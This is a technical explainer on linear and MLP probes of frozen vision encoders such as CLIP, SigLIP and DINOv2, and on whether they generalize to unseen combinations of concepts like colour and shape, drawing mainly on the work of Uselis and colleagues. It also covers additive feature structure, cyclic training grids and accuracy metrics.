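# Probing Frozen Vision Models for Compositional Concepts on Unseen Combinations

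## Frozen features, probes and unseen combinations

Probing a frozen vision model on unseen combinations tests how a neural network represents what is in an image. An experimenter takes a model already trained on millions or billions of images, keeps its weights fixed, and trains a small classifier on its outputs to name properties such as colour and shape. For example, the classifier's training images might include red squares and blue circles but no red circles. Its accuracy on red circles is then evidence about whether the model's outputs represent colour and shape as properties that can be recombined, or only as familiar combinations.

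The large model is normally a vision foundation model, a network that a laboratory trains once, at considerable expense, and that other people reuse for many tasks. In this test it serves as the *encoder*, which turns an image into a list of numbers. These numbers are the image's *features* (researchers also write "representation" or "embedding").

Most encoders in current use are vision transformers, the design described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which every vector can use information from all the others. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors, called *patch tokens*. Many vision transformers also have a *summary token*, usually written CLS for "class", which is an extra vector that belongs to no patch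 and gathers information from the whole image. In a mid-sized model, each of these vectors has 768 numbers. To get a single vector per image, an experimenter can take the summary token or average the patch tokens.

### Three families of encoder

CLIP, SigLIP and DINO recur throughout this research, and what separates them is mostly what their training rewarded.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 of them), compares every image with every text, raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatches. Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the vectors of the i-th image and its text, both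 scaled to length one, and t for a learned scale. The image half of the loss is then

−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ],

and the text half is the same with the roles swapped. The sum in the denominator turns the task into multiple choice: which of these 32,768 texts came with this picture? Nobody labels colours or shapes. CLIP has a reason to represent colour only so far as colour helps to match pictures with texts.

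*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, which matches images with texts as CLIP does but treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no decision instead of a multiple choice. The loss for each pair is −log σ(mᵢⱼ(t xᵢ·yⱼ + b)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; mᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch; and b is a learned offset, which starts at −10 because mismatches vastly outnumber true pairs. Treating pairs separately saves memory and removes the need to normalize over the whole batch. As in CLIP, the training signal for the features comes from text.

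DINO uses no text at all. In the first version, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, described, two copies of one network look at different crops of the same image. The "student" copy receives two large crops and several small ones, the "teacher" copy receives only the large ones, and training adjusts the student until its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. (Left alone, both copies could settle on one constant output for every image; two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, prevent this.)

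DINO's training also distorts the crops, partly by randomly shifting their colours, so the objective rewards outputs that stay the same when colours change. But the objective is applied to the output of the projection head, a small extra network at the end, and experimenters take their features from before that head. Colour information could well survive in those features, but a probe is needed to measure whether it does.

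In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a second task, in which the student has to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. They trained on 142 million images, most of them picked from a pool of 1.2 billion web images for their similarity to curated collections. They left text out partly because, they argued, captions describe images only roughly, so a model that learns from them may drop whatever the captions omit. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has about 7 billion parameters, and its main training set holds 1,689 million images from a pool of some 17 billion Instagram pictures. At that scale, long training made each patch token drift towards describing the whole image instead of its own patch. Gram anchoring counters this by keeping the pairwise similarities among an image's patch tokens close to those from an earlier stage of the same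 model.

The families have since begun to merge. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) starts from SigLIP's matching loss and adds a captioning task. For the last fifth of training, it also adds DINO-style objectives, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs while some image patches are hidden from the student. The training data come from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion texts. SigLIP 2 also gets its summary vector differently, by attention pooling, a learned weighting of the patch tokens. Because newer models like this one mix the two kinds of training, comparisons between caption-trained and self-supervised encoders are cleaner for older models.

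### Freezing and probing

Freezing an encoder means keeping its weights fixed while training another model on top of it. Fine-tuning instead keeps adjusting the encoder for the new task, and often scores higher. Radford and colleagues chose not to fine-tune when they evaluated CLIP's features, because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn. This reason applies even more strongly here, because the aim is to test what the encoder already represents, and fine-tuning would change that.

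The small classifier on top is called the *probe*. The term comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who attached a linear classifier to every layer of several image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the classifiers to thermometers, which measure something without altering it. Their probes predicted the networks' own object classes, but they noted that probes could predict any other property instead. Language researchers had begun similar work slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 studies of word vectors and reviews later objections to the method in language research.

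A *linear probe* for colour has one weight vector w and one offset b for each colour. Given the features z of an image, it computes a score for each colour v and picks the highest:

predicted colour = the v that maximizes w_v·z + b_v.

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, softmax(Wz + b), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct colour. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With three colours and 768 features, the probe has 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 parameters, compared with about 85 million in a mid-sized encoder.

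An *MLP probe* (for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers between the features z and the scores. It computes h = max(0, W₁z + b₁) and takes its scores from h instead of z, so it can respond to curved and conditional patterns in the features. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tried linear probes and MLP probes with one or two hidden layers of 512 units. With one such layer, the probe has about 395,000 parameters.

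A simple probe is preferable to a more powerful one because its accuracy measures how easily a simple rule can extract a property from the features. Whether the property is present in some form is seldom in doubt, since the pixels themselves determine the colour and shape of a plainly drawn object. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain all the information in the photograph, but a person could spot the lion in time only from the photograph.

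The text network in CLIP or SigLIP can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector that can serve as w in the formula above. The formal framework in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats the usual way of classifying images with CLIP as a linear probe whose weights come from language instead of labelled pictures.

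### A grid of colours and shapes

Uselis and colleagues' 2025 paper supplies the vocabulary, and its running example is small enough to work through. A *concept* is a property that varies from image to image, such as colour. Red, blue and green are its *values*. A *combination* is one choice of value for every concept. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, and an experimenter might divide them like this:

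| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | train | held out | train |
| **Blue** | train | train | held out |
| **Green** | held out | train | train |

Each cell stands for many images, in which the object's position, size or angle also varies but is not labelled. The probes train on six of the nine cells, so the *coverage* is two thirds. Every colour and every shape appears in two training cells, so only the pairings in the held-out cells are new. One probe predicts the colour and another the shape, and random guessing would get each right a third of the time.

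Holding out combinations makes shape and colour correlated in the training set. If no training circle is red, a colour probe can treat roundness as evidence against red. Relying on this correlation doesn't hurt the probe's training accuracy, but it causes errors on the held-out red circles.

The simplest question is whether a probe can read colour from the features at all. To test this, the experimenter trains the probe on all nine cells and tests it on fresh images from the same nine. The resulting accuracy is the *decodability* of colour. A harder question is whether a probe can read colour on unseen combinations, which requires training on the six cells and testing on the other three. Neuroscientists make the same distinction when they analyse brain recordings. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts ordinary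 decoding, where every experimental condition appears in both training and test, with "cross-condition generalization performance", where the test conditions are new to the decoder.

A probe can decode a concept perfectly when trained on every combination, yet fail on a combination held out of training. Suppose an encoder has nine outputs, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, so that a red circle switches on the "red circle" output and leaves the other eight at zero. A probe trained on all nine combinations decodes colour perfectly by putting its weight for red on the three red outputs. If red circles are held out, no training image switches on their output, so the weight attached to it stays at its starting value of zero and the probe can only guess the colour of a red circle. An encoder with six outputs, three for colours and three for shapes, would avoid this problem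 because red squares and red triangles would train the weight on the "red" output. Real features consist of hundreds of dense numbers and match neither of these simplified encoders.

An encoder might store colour and shape as separate parts. In one precise version of this, linear factorization, the features of a red circle equal a vector for red plus a vector for circle. A probe's success on held-out combinations makes such a structure more plausible but does not establish it, because the probe is right whenever the correct colour gets the highest score, even if the margin is small or the features have some other structure. Uselis and colleagues therefore measure decodability, accuracy on unseen combinations and linear factorization separately.

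The grid also assumes one object per picture. A scene with a red square and a blue circle raises the further problem of matching each colour to its shape, known as binding.

### Why combinations outrun data

With k concepts of n values each, there are nᵏ combinations. Ten concepts of ten values each make 10 billion combinations, so a dataset as large as WebLI, with its 10 billion images, could show each one only once. Even MPI3D, a dataset of a robot arm holding a single object in a tightly controlled laboratory scene, needs 1,036,800 images to show every combination of its seven varying properties once.

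Web photographs also cover the possible combinations unevenly. Uselis and colleagues tabulated adjectives against nouns in LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web images, and found most cells empty. "Melted apple" is one of their examples of a plausible pair that rarely or never occurs. More data helps only slowly, because each added concept multiplies the number of cells. With ten concepts that each take ten values, an encoder that learned every combination separately would have to learn 10 billion items, while one that learned how to combine values would need to learn only that and the hundred values themselves.

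Covering every combination is also a problem when training a probe, and there are fewer images to do it with because people have to label them. A probe that works on combinations missing from its training data is useful for that reason alone.

### Where held-out combinations came from

Testing a learner on new arrangements of familiar parts is older than probing and came from an argument about language and thought. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for systematicity, meaning that a person who understands some arrangements of known parts thereby understands others. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested networks for this ability with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data includes "jump" only by itself but includes other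 verbs, such as "run" and "walk", in every kind of compound. The network must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". In a grid with verbs as rows and modifiers as columns, this holds out nearly a whole row.

Compositional zero-shot learning is a related task in computer vision, in which a classifier must recognize attribute-object pairs that were missing from its training set. Researchers usually trained the whole classifier for this task. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) instead trained an encoder on unlabelled images, froze it, fitted simple (mostly linear) models to its features using a small number of labels, and tested those models on new combinations. They kept the models simple so that any success could be attributed to the encoder. The held-out combinations were also absent from the encoder's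 training, because the unlabelled images came from the training side of the split. This can't be guaranteed for CLIP or DINOv3, whose pretraining images very probably included combinations such as red circles, so in work on such encoders "unseen" means unseen by the probe.

Uselis and colleagues ran the test on pretrained CLIP and DINO encoders in their 2025 paper and added SigLIP in their 2026 paper. *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) applies the test to frozen DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 encoders by leaving out a cell of the grid, and presents the procedure as one of the systematic-generalization tests that Lake and Baroni began.

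## How the test is run and what it has found

Uselis and colleagues (2025) reduced the design of the test to two numbers, n and k. Each of two concepts can take n values, and each value appears in k training combinations. If the concepts are colour and shape, for example, k = 1 means that each colour appears with only one shape in training, and k = n − 1 means that it appears with every shape but one.

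### From a grid to a score

The experimenter first picks two concepts from a dataset and n values of each, spread evenly over those available. With ten colours and n = 3, the values are colours 0, 3 and 6. The combinations form an n × n grid.

A cyclic rule then picks the training cells. Number the values of each concept from 0 to n − 1. The cell in row i and column j belongs to the training set if

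(i − j) mod n < k,

where "mod n" means that counting wraps round, so that −1 becomes n − 1. For n = 4 and k = 2, the rule gives this grid:

| | Square (0) | Circle (1) | Triangle (2) | Star (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red (0)** | train | held out | held out | train |
| **Blue (1)** | train | train | held out | held out |
| **Green (2)** | held out | train | train | held out |
| **Yellow (3)** | held out | held out | train | train |

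The training cells form a diagonal band, with exactly k in every row and column, so nk cells train the probe, n(n − k) cells test it, and the coverage is k/n. The earlier grid of three colours and three shapes is the case n = 3, k = 2. Drawing eight of these sixteen cells at random could leave yellow with one training cell or none, and the probe might then fail on yellow simply because it had trained on too few yellow combinations. The rule also lets other researchers rebuild the same split.

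Next, the experimenter fills each cell with images that vary in unlabelled properties. In an example from Uselis and colleagues, eight training cells, each with 8 positions and 12 rotations, give 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 images. Without this variation, each cell would hold a single image, and a probe could do well in training by memorizing a few feature vectors.

The probe then trains on the frozen features of the images in the training cells. It has a separate set of n outputs for each concept, one for the colours and one for the shapes, so no output stands for a combination such as "red circle". Both sets train at the same time, for 100 passes through the data.

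Finally, the probe classifies images from the held-out cells. The experimenter computes the share of correct answers for each concept and averages the two.

Uselis and colleagues tried to make the conditions as favourable as possible. They kept whichever of their linear and MLP probes did best, and used accuracy on the test combinations to decide when to stop training. Their scores are therefore closer to an upper estimate than to what a practitioner would get without seeing the test data.

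### The encoders and the pictures

The 2025 paper tests four frozen encoders. Two are ResNet-50 convolutional networks, one trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet and the other trained with the original DINO method. The other two are large vision transformers with 14 × 14 pixel patches (ViT-L/14), one from DINOv2 and one from CLIP.

This choice allows two comparisons between encoders of the same design. Both ResNet-50s were trained on ImageNet photographs, DINO without the labels, so they differ mainly in their training objective. DINOv2 and CLIP differ in both their objective and their training images.

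Uselis and colleagues used six image datasets in which the maker controls every property. The table lists the largest grid for each, and random guessing scores 1/n.

| Dataset | Pictures | Labelled pair | Largest n | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUG | photorealistic renderings of animals | animal, background | 60 | 1.7% |
| FunnySprites | abstract outlines | shape, colour | 14 | 7.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | tinted handwritten digits | digit, colour | 10 | 10% |
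| 3D Shapes | simple solids in a room | size, object colour | 8 | 12.5% |
| dSprites | flat shapes | size, orientation | 6 | 16.7% |
| MPI3D | photographs of a robot arm's object | shape, colour | 6 | 16.7% |

From dSprites they kept only the heart. A square turned by 90 degrees looks the same as before, so its orientation label would be partly meaningless, and a heart has no such symmetry. FunnySprites is their own addition and avoids symmetry too: each figure connects between 5 and 15 points on a 128 × 128 pixel grid. (The paper is inconsistent about its second concept. The overview of datasets lists colour, but the sample pictures pair shape with orientation.)

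### Training from scratch

To find out what pretraining contributes, Uselis and colleagues compared the frozen encoders with a ResNet-50 that had none. They trained it from random weights on the same kind of grid, with one linear output layer per concept. This network has an advantage over a probe because training can adjust all of its weights to the two concepts, but it is also at a disadvantage because it learns only from the pictures in the training cells.

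On a small grid, with n = 3 and k = 2, the network classified familiar combinations almost perfectly but was far less accurate on new ones. For the digits of Coloured MNIST, accuracy fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This suggests that the network had learned the correlation between digit and colour in the training set, which led it to wrong answers on new combinations.

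The size of the drop varied by concept. In every dataset, at least one concept had a fairly small drop, ranging from 3% (orientation in FunnySprites) to 17% (object colour in 3D Shapes).

Another network design might have scored higher than the ResNet-50, so Uselis and colleagues also trained vision transformers from scratch, varying their depth, width, patch size and learning rate. In-distribution accuracy was about the same for both designs. On new combinations in FunnySprites, when training paired every value with 13 of its 14 partners, the ResNet-50 scored 80.1% and the transformer 66.0%. They write that the ResNet-50 was consistently ahead, but in their table the transformer led by 71.0% to 66.0% on Coloured MNIST with 4 of 10 partners. The ResNet-50 is still a reasonable baseline. With 8 of 10 partners on Coloured MNIST it scored 95.1%, which leaves very little room for a pretrained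 encoder to do better.

Earlier work had already shown models failing on recombined properties. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained and tested more than 2,000 models on images from dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D and a set of generated faces. The models were built with 17 learning methods, some with labels and some without. They had to infer properties such as size and colour in new combinations, and also at values between or beyond those in training. All of the methods struggled, even though the training sets were random samples covering 70% of all combinations, according to Uselis and colleagues (2026).

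Most of those models were trained only on the benchmark's images. Researchers can now freeze and probe encoders trained on hundreds of millions of web images, with little compute. The earlier result shows how hard recombination is for a network trained from scratch, but it is weak evidence of what an encoder like CLIP or DINOv2 can do.

### What the frozen encoders add

In the 2025 experiments, all four pretrained encoders generalized better than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and the two large transformers did best. None of the four was reliable on new combinations, but all improved as the probe was trained on more combinations.

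For the main figure behind this result, Uselis and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by that model's own maximum before combining the datasets, so that datasets of different difficulty would be on one scale. An encoder whose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% as coverage grows therefore has the same curve as one whose accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The figure shows how much accuracy an encoder loses, relative to its own best, when combinations are missing, but it is a poor guide to how high that best is.

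On FunnySprites with n = 14 and k = 13, the probe trains on 182 of the 196 combinations, leaving out exactly one pairing for each shape. For each pretrained model, the better of the linear probe and the probe with two hidden layers reached an accuracy of 95% with DINOv2, 92% with the DINO ResNet-50, 84% with CLIP and 82% with the ImageNet ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80.1% at the same coverage.

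The benefit of pretraining ranges from marginal to large. For the ImageNet ResNet-50 it is about two points, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion when the numbers come from two separate tables. For DINOv2 it is fifteen points, even though the encoder was not adapted to the sprites.

The two pretrained ResNet-50s give the cleanest comparison here because they share a design and a set of training photographs. The one trained without labels, DINO, scores ten points higher. A plausible reason is that a network trained to name object classes can discard whatever doesn't help with naming, while DINO's objective doesn't select for this. CLIP's score fits the same explanation, particularly if the second concept was orientation, since captions rarely mention the angle of an object. But these results come from one dataset of abstract outlines, and the ranking may not hold for photographs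 of animals.

CLIP's probe gets about 16% of readings wrong, even though only one partner per value is missing from its training data. The features may entangle the two concepts, so that a new pairing misleads the probe. Or CLIP's features may represent these odd outlines poorly, in which case the probe would make many of the same mistakes on familiar combinations. Decodability would help distinguish these explanations, but Uselis and colleagues report it only for the networks they trained from scratch, so the error can't be attributed to novelty alone.

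Missing combinations do cause part of the problem, though. When training included a quarter of the combinations, the best probes on the same four encoders scored between 59% and 70%. The features were identical in both cases, so the lower accuracy comes from the probes' training data rather than from information lost in the encoders.

### More encoders and more concepts

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues changed the protocol in several ways. They labelled every property that varies in a dataset, instead of only two. They trained one linear probe per concept (six for dSprites) on 10% of all combinations, tested the probes on another 10%, and averaged the accuracy over the concepts.

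The list of encoders grew from four to 28 checkpoints (saved versions of trained models). It includes OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and all three generations of DINO, along with OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, which are open reconstructions of CLIP and its training data. The checkpoints range from about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The DINOv3 versions have at most 303 million, far fewer than the full model.

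They also added a control that the 2025 comparison lacked, a randomly initialized baseline. This is an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 with untrained weights, probed in the same way as the others. An untrained network still passes on a good deal of information about the pixels, and a linear probe can exploit some of it, so chance is too low a bar. Whatever a trained encoder scores above the baseline is evidence for the effect of pretraining. (The control is not perfect. It has 768 features, while the smallest DINO models have 384, so for those encoders it differs in size as well as in training.)

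The main results come from three datasets. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy expected from guessing, calculated using the number of values per concept.

| Dataset | Labelled concepts (number of values) | Combinations | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | animal (68), background (64), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 | 17.4% |
| dSprites | colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 180,000 | 15.0% |
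| MPI3D | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal and vertical axis (10 each) | 64,800 | 24.3% |

On each of the three datasets, the untrained network had one of the lowest accuracies, and the pretrained encoders scored higher. In some versions of the test on dSprites and MPI3D, accuracies were close to the maximum, which made differences between encoders hard to see. The differences were clearer on PUG-Animal. Encoders with higher accuracy also tended to have features closer to a sum of one vector per concept value. This relationship held when Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%.

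These results look better than those of 2025, but "unseen" is a weaker condition here. In the two-concept grid, a held-out pair never occurs in training. In dSprites with six labelled concepts, training on a tenth of the combinations still means training on 18,000 images. There are only 30 pairs of colour and shape, so if the training combinations are a random draw, each pair appears in about 600 of those images. A held-out red heart is then new only in its exact mixture of colour, shape, size, angle and position, because the probe was trained on hundreds of other red hearts. A probe could therefore have near-perfect accuracy on this test and still do poorly on a pair that never appeared in training.

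PUG-Animal comes closer to the older test because two of its concepts have many values. Each pairing of an animal with a background occurs in only nine images, one for every choice of size and texture. When a random tenth of the images is used for training, about 43% of test images (0.9⁸) have none of the other eight images with the same pairing in the training set, so the probe has never seen that animal against that background. This may be one reason why accuracy on PUG-Animal stays further from the ceiling, though telling apart 68 animals is also harder than telling apart three shapes.

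Encoders with a text network can be tested without training a probe. Uselis and colleagues turned phrases such as "A picture of a small object" into vectors and used these to classify PUG-Animal images. They did the same with ImageNet-AO, a collection of images each labeled with an adjective and a noun, using only the 80 most common adjectives and 80 most common nouns. Encoders with more additive features were again more accurate, and an untrained network again did badly.

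They still preferred trained probes for the main experiments. A rotation of 40 degrees or a cluttered background is hard to describe in words, and when a text vector fails, the cause may be the wording or the text network rather than the image features.

### Average accuracy and joint accuracy

Both papers average accuracy over concepts. An alternative is *joint accuracy*, the share of images for which the probes get every concept right. It can be much lower than the average.

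If the colour probe and the shape probe are each right on 80 of 100 images of held-out combinations, their average accuracy is 80%. If both fail on the same 20 images, the joint accuracy (the share of images on which both are right) is also 80%. If they fail on different images, one probe is wrong on 40 images and the joint accuracy is 60%. If their errors are independent, the joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

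In general, with c concepts and an average accuracy of A, the joint accuracy J satisfies

1 − c(1 − A) ≤ J ≤ A.

The upper limit holds because joint accuracy can't exceed the accuracy on the weakest concept, which can't exceed the average. Joint accuracy reaches the lower limit when no two errors fall on the same image. For two concepts, the range is fairly narrow. On FunnySprites, CLIP's average of 84% implies a joint accuracy between 68% and 84%, and DINOv2's average of 95% implies one between 90% and 95%. With the six concepts of dSprites, an average of 95% allows a joint accuracy anywhere from 70% to 95%, and it would be about 74% if errors were independent.

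Average accuracy also doesn't show which concept fails. On PUG-Animal, for example, probes that always got size and texture right but only guessed the animal and background would average (100 + 100 + 1.5 + 1.6) / 4, or about 51%. That is nearly three times what guessing all four concepts would give, and it would look like respectable partial success. But these probes would get all four concepts right on only about one image in 4,352.

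Real encoders are also uneven in this way, though less extremely. When Uselis and colleagues classified MPI3D photographs using one recovered vector per concept value instead of a trained probe, every encoder was almost perfect on colour and worse on shape. Averaging the two results would understate the accuracy on colour and overstate it on shape.

There is still a reasonable case for averaging accuracy across concepts. Joint accuracy falls as the number of concepts grows, even if each probe stays equally accurate. If every probe is 95% accurate and errors are independent, joint accuracy is 90% for two concepts and 70% for seven, so MPI3D would look harder than a two-concept dataset just because it has more labels. Joint accuracy also counts mistakes about camera height, which don't matter to someone who only wants to read colour.

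The theory in the 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues, however, sets a stricter standard. Its definition of compositional generalization requires a probe to get every concept right on every combination, which means a joint accuracy of 100%. An average accuracy of 100% would also meet that standard, but a probe that averages 95% over seven concepts could still make errors on more than a third of the images. Publishing each concept's accuracy alongside the joint accuracy would show how far an encoder is from meeting the definition and which concepts cause the errors.

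## Why additive features let a probe recombine concepts

Suppose that changing a square into a circle shifts an encoder's features by the same amount whether the object is red or blue. A probe could then learn about circles from blue circles and about red from red squares, and red circles would hold no surprises. Linear factorization is the exact form of this condition. It holds when the features z of every combination are a sum of one vector per concept value:

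z(red, circle) = u(red) + u(circle),

and likewise for every other colour and shape. A further concept such as size would add another vector to each sum. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, gave this definition in a study of CLIP's text vectors, and Uselis and colleagues adopted it for image features.

### A rectangle with a missing corner

Two features are enough for an example. The table gives each value a vector and fills each cell with the sum.

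| | Square (1, 0) | Circle (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Red (0, 1)** | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |
| **Blue (0, 4)** | (1, 4) | (5, 4) |

The four cells are the corners of a rectangle. With two features and two colours, a linear probe's decision boundary is a straight line with one colour on each side. If a line can separate the training points, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves the boundary towards the *maximum-margin* boundary, the line with the widest gap to the nearest points on both sides.

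If we hold out the red circle and train the probes on the other three cells, the colour boundary is the horizontal line y = 2.5, halfway between the red square and the blue cells. The shape boundary is the vertical line x = 3. The red circle at (5, 1) lies below the colour boundary and to the right of the shape boundary, so the probes correctly classify it as red and as a circle.

Now suppose the encoder places red circles at (5, 3) and leaves the other cells alone. The training data don't change, so the probes don't either. But red circles are above the colour probe's boundary at 2.5, so it classifies them as blue. Both concepts are still perfectly decodable. A colour probe trained on all four cells would put its boundary between heights 3 and 4 and make no mistakes, but the three training cells don't determine where that boundary should go.

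Something similar happens in real networks. When Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 25% to 75% of the combinations, linear probes fitted afterwards on all combinations could read each concept with 100% accuracy, but the networks' accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. *Beyond Decodability* also describes features that a linear probe can decode but that lack the linear structure needed for new combinations.

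### What additivity fixes and what it leaves open

Other vectors would give the same four sums as those in the table, for example if we added (2, 7) to both colours and subtracted it from both shapes. The vector for red is therefore not meaningful by itself, but the difference between red and blue is. Trager and colleagues remove this ambiguity by centring the vectors. They subtract the mean of all the cells and require the colour vectors to sum to zero and the shape vectors to sum to zero. Here the mean is (3, 2.5), red becomes (0, −1.5) and circle becomes (2, 0). Centred vectors are unique for a given grid, but they depend on the other values in it, so adding green would usually change the vector for red.

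Additivity strictly limits how many dimensions the features can span. The features of nine cells could point in nine independent directions, but additive features span at most five dimensions. In general, the limit is one plus the sum of (number of values − 1) over the concepts. For the 39,168 combinations in PUG-Animal, the limit is 1 + 67 + 63 + 2 + 2 = 135 dimensions, and arbitrary features would almost never fit into so few.

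Trager and colleagues offer a reason why CLIP's vectors might be close to additive. CLIP's probability for a text given an image is proportional to exp(u·v), where u is the text vector and v is the image vector. If u is a sum of concept vectors, this expression becomes a product with one factor per concept. Provided that the image vectors span the whole space, the text vectors are additive exactly when the concepts are independent given the image under the model's probabilities. Independence is reasonable for a picture of one red circle, since someone who can see the picture learns nothing more about the circle's colour from being told its shape. It is less reasonable for a phrase like "green house", which has a meaning of its own. The argument also applies to text vectors, while a probe works on image features.

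### Two combinations per value

In the rectangle, three cells determine the fourth:

z(red, circle) = z(red, square) − z(blue, square) + z(blue, circle).

Uselis and colleagues extended this to n colours and n shapes in their 2025 paper. They proved by construction that if the features are additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, training on k = 2 combinations per value is enough to build a linear classifier that is right on all n(n − 2) others.

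Start by averaging the features of the images in each training cell. If every cell has the same mix of positions, sizes and other unlabelled properties, these contribute equally to every average. The average for colour i and shape j is then

f(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j),

where m is the mean over the whole grid, the colour vectors a sum to zero, and so do the shape vectors b. In the cyclic design, every colour and every shape appears in exactly two of the 2n training cells. Averaging over the training cells therefore cancels the a's and the b's and leaves m, even though most of the grid is missing. Subtracting m gives 2n equations of the form a(i) + b(j) = v(i, j), with 2n unknown vectors.

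We can solve for the vectors in the previous section's four-by-four grid by expressing each one in terms of red. The red-square cell gives square, the blue-square cell then gives blue, and the blue-circle cell gives circle. Continuing through green, triangle and yellow, we reach star after seven cells. The eighth cell, red star, adds no new information because we already have star in terms of red.

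This system has rank 2n − 1, rather than the full rank of 2n that Uselis and colleagues state. The equations for the red square, blue circle, green triangle and yellow star add up to the sum of all eight vectors, and so do the remaining four equations, so any one of the eight follows from the other seven. This leaves the ambiguity described earlier, since any vector t can be subtracted from all the shape vectors and added to all the colour vectors. Requiring the colour vectors to sum to zero removes the ambiguity, which never affected the predicted features of unseen combinations. The proposition still holds despite the error, but a program can't invert the 2n × 2n matrix and should use least squares instead. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues give the correct rank, 1 + c(n − 1) for c concepts, which is 2n − 1 when c = 2.

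The last step turns the vectors into a probe. The independence condition is that the cells' features span 2n − 1 dimensions, the most that additivity allows. There is then a weight vector w for red that gives zero for every shape vector, 1 − 1/n for the red vector and −1/n for every other colour vector. With these weights, the score for red is higher by exactly 1 on red cells than on all the others, whatever the shape. The same construction works for every colour and shape. (This covers the cell averages. For single images, the weights must also ignore position, size and whatever else varies within a cell.)

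Independence is impossible once 2n − 1 exceeds the number of features, and Uselis and colleagues expect it to break down as the number of values grows. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, superposition, in which there are more concepts than dimensions. A linear probe may then fail even though the features are linear mixtures of concepts.

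### The training cells have to connect

The number of partners per value is not what makes the proof work. Consider another design with n = 4 and k = 2:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | train | train | held out | held out |
| **Blue** | train | train | held out | held out |
| **Green** | held out | held out | train | train |
| **Yellow** | held out | held out | train | train |

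Every value still has two partners and there are still eight equations. But adding any vector t to red, blue, triangle and star, and subtracting it from green, yellow, square and circle, leaves all eight training sums unchanged. The colours and the shapes also each still sum to zero. The predicted features of a red triangle, however, shift by 2t, so the training data cannot determine where red triangles lie.

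The training set can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every colour and every shape and a line between two dots whenever their combination is in the set. The training cells determine the features of every unseen combination exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path leads from any dot to any other. The cyclic design with k = 2 produces a single loop through all 2n dots. The block design produces two separate loops, which lowers the rank from 2n − 1 to 2n − 2.

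Each value doesn't need two partners either. One full row and one full column of the grid connect all the values using only 2n − 1 cells, although most values then appear in a single training combination.

Real features are only roughly additive, so the number of training cells needed to reconstruct an unseen combination also matters. In the four-by-four cyclic grid, every unseen combination is an alternating sum of three training cells. With 60 values per concept, as in the largest PUG grid, the shortest alternating sum for some combinations has 59 terms, and each term can add its own deviation from additivity.

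### Classifying with the recovered vectors

In the 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues applied the recovery procedure to their four pretrained encoders. They solved for one vector per value from a k = 2 design, then classified images by projecting their features onto these vectors.

No encoder reached the perfect accuracy that ideal features would give under the proposition, but accuracy on some concepts came close. On PUG-Animal, every encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on the background. On each dataset in the main comparison, the best encoder exceeded 90% on at least one concept. CLIP was strongest on colour in Coloured MNIST and on object colour in 3D Shapes. DINOv2 was strongest on size, shape, orientation and animal identity.

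This split fits the encoders' training objectives, since captions often name colours while DINO's objective rewards ignoring changes of colour. But the two encoders also learned from different images, so the objective may not be the cause.

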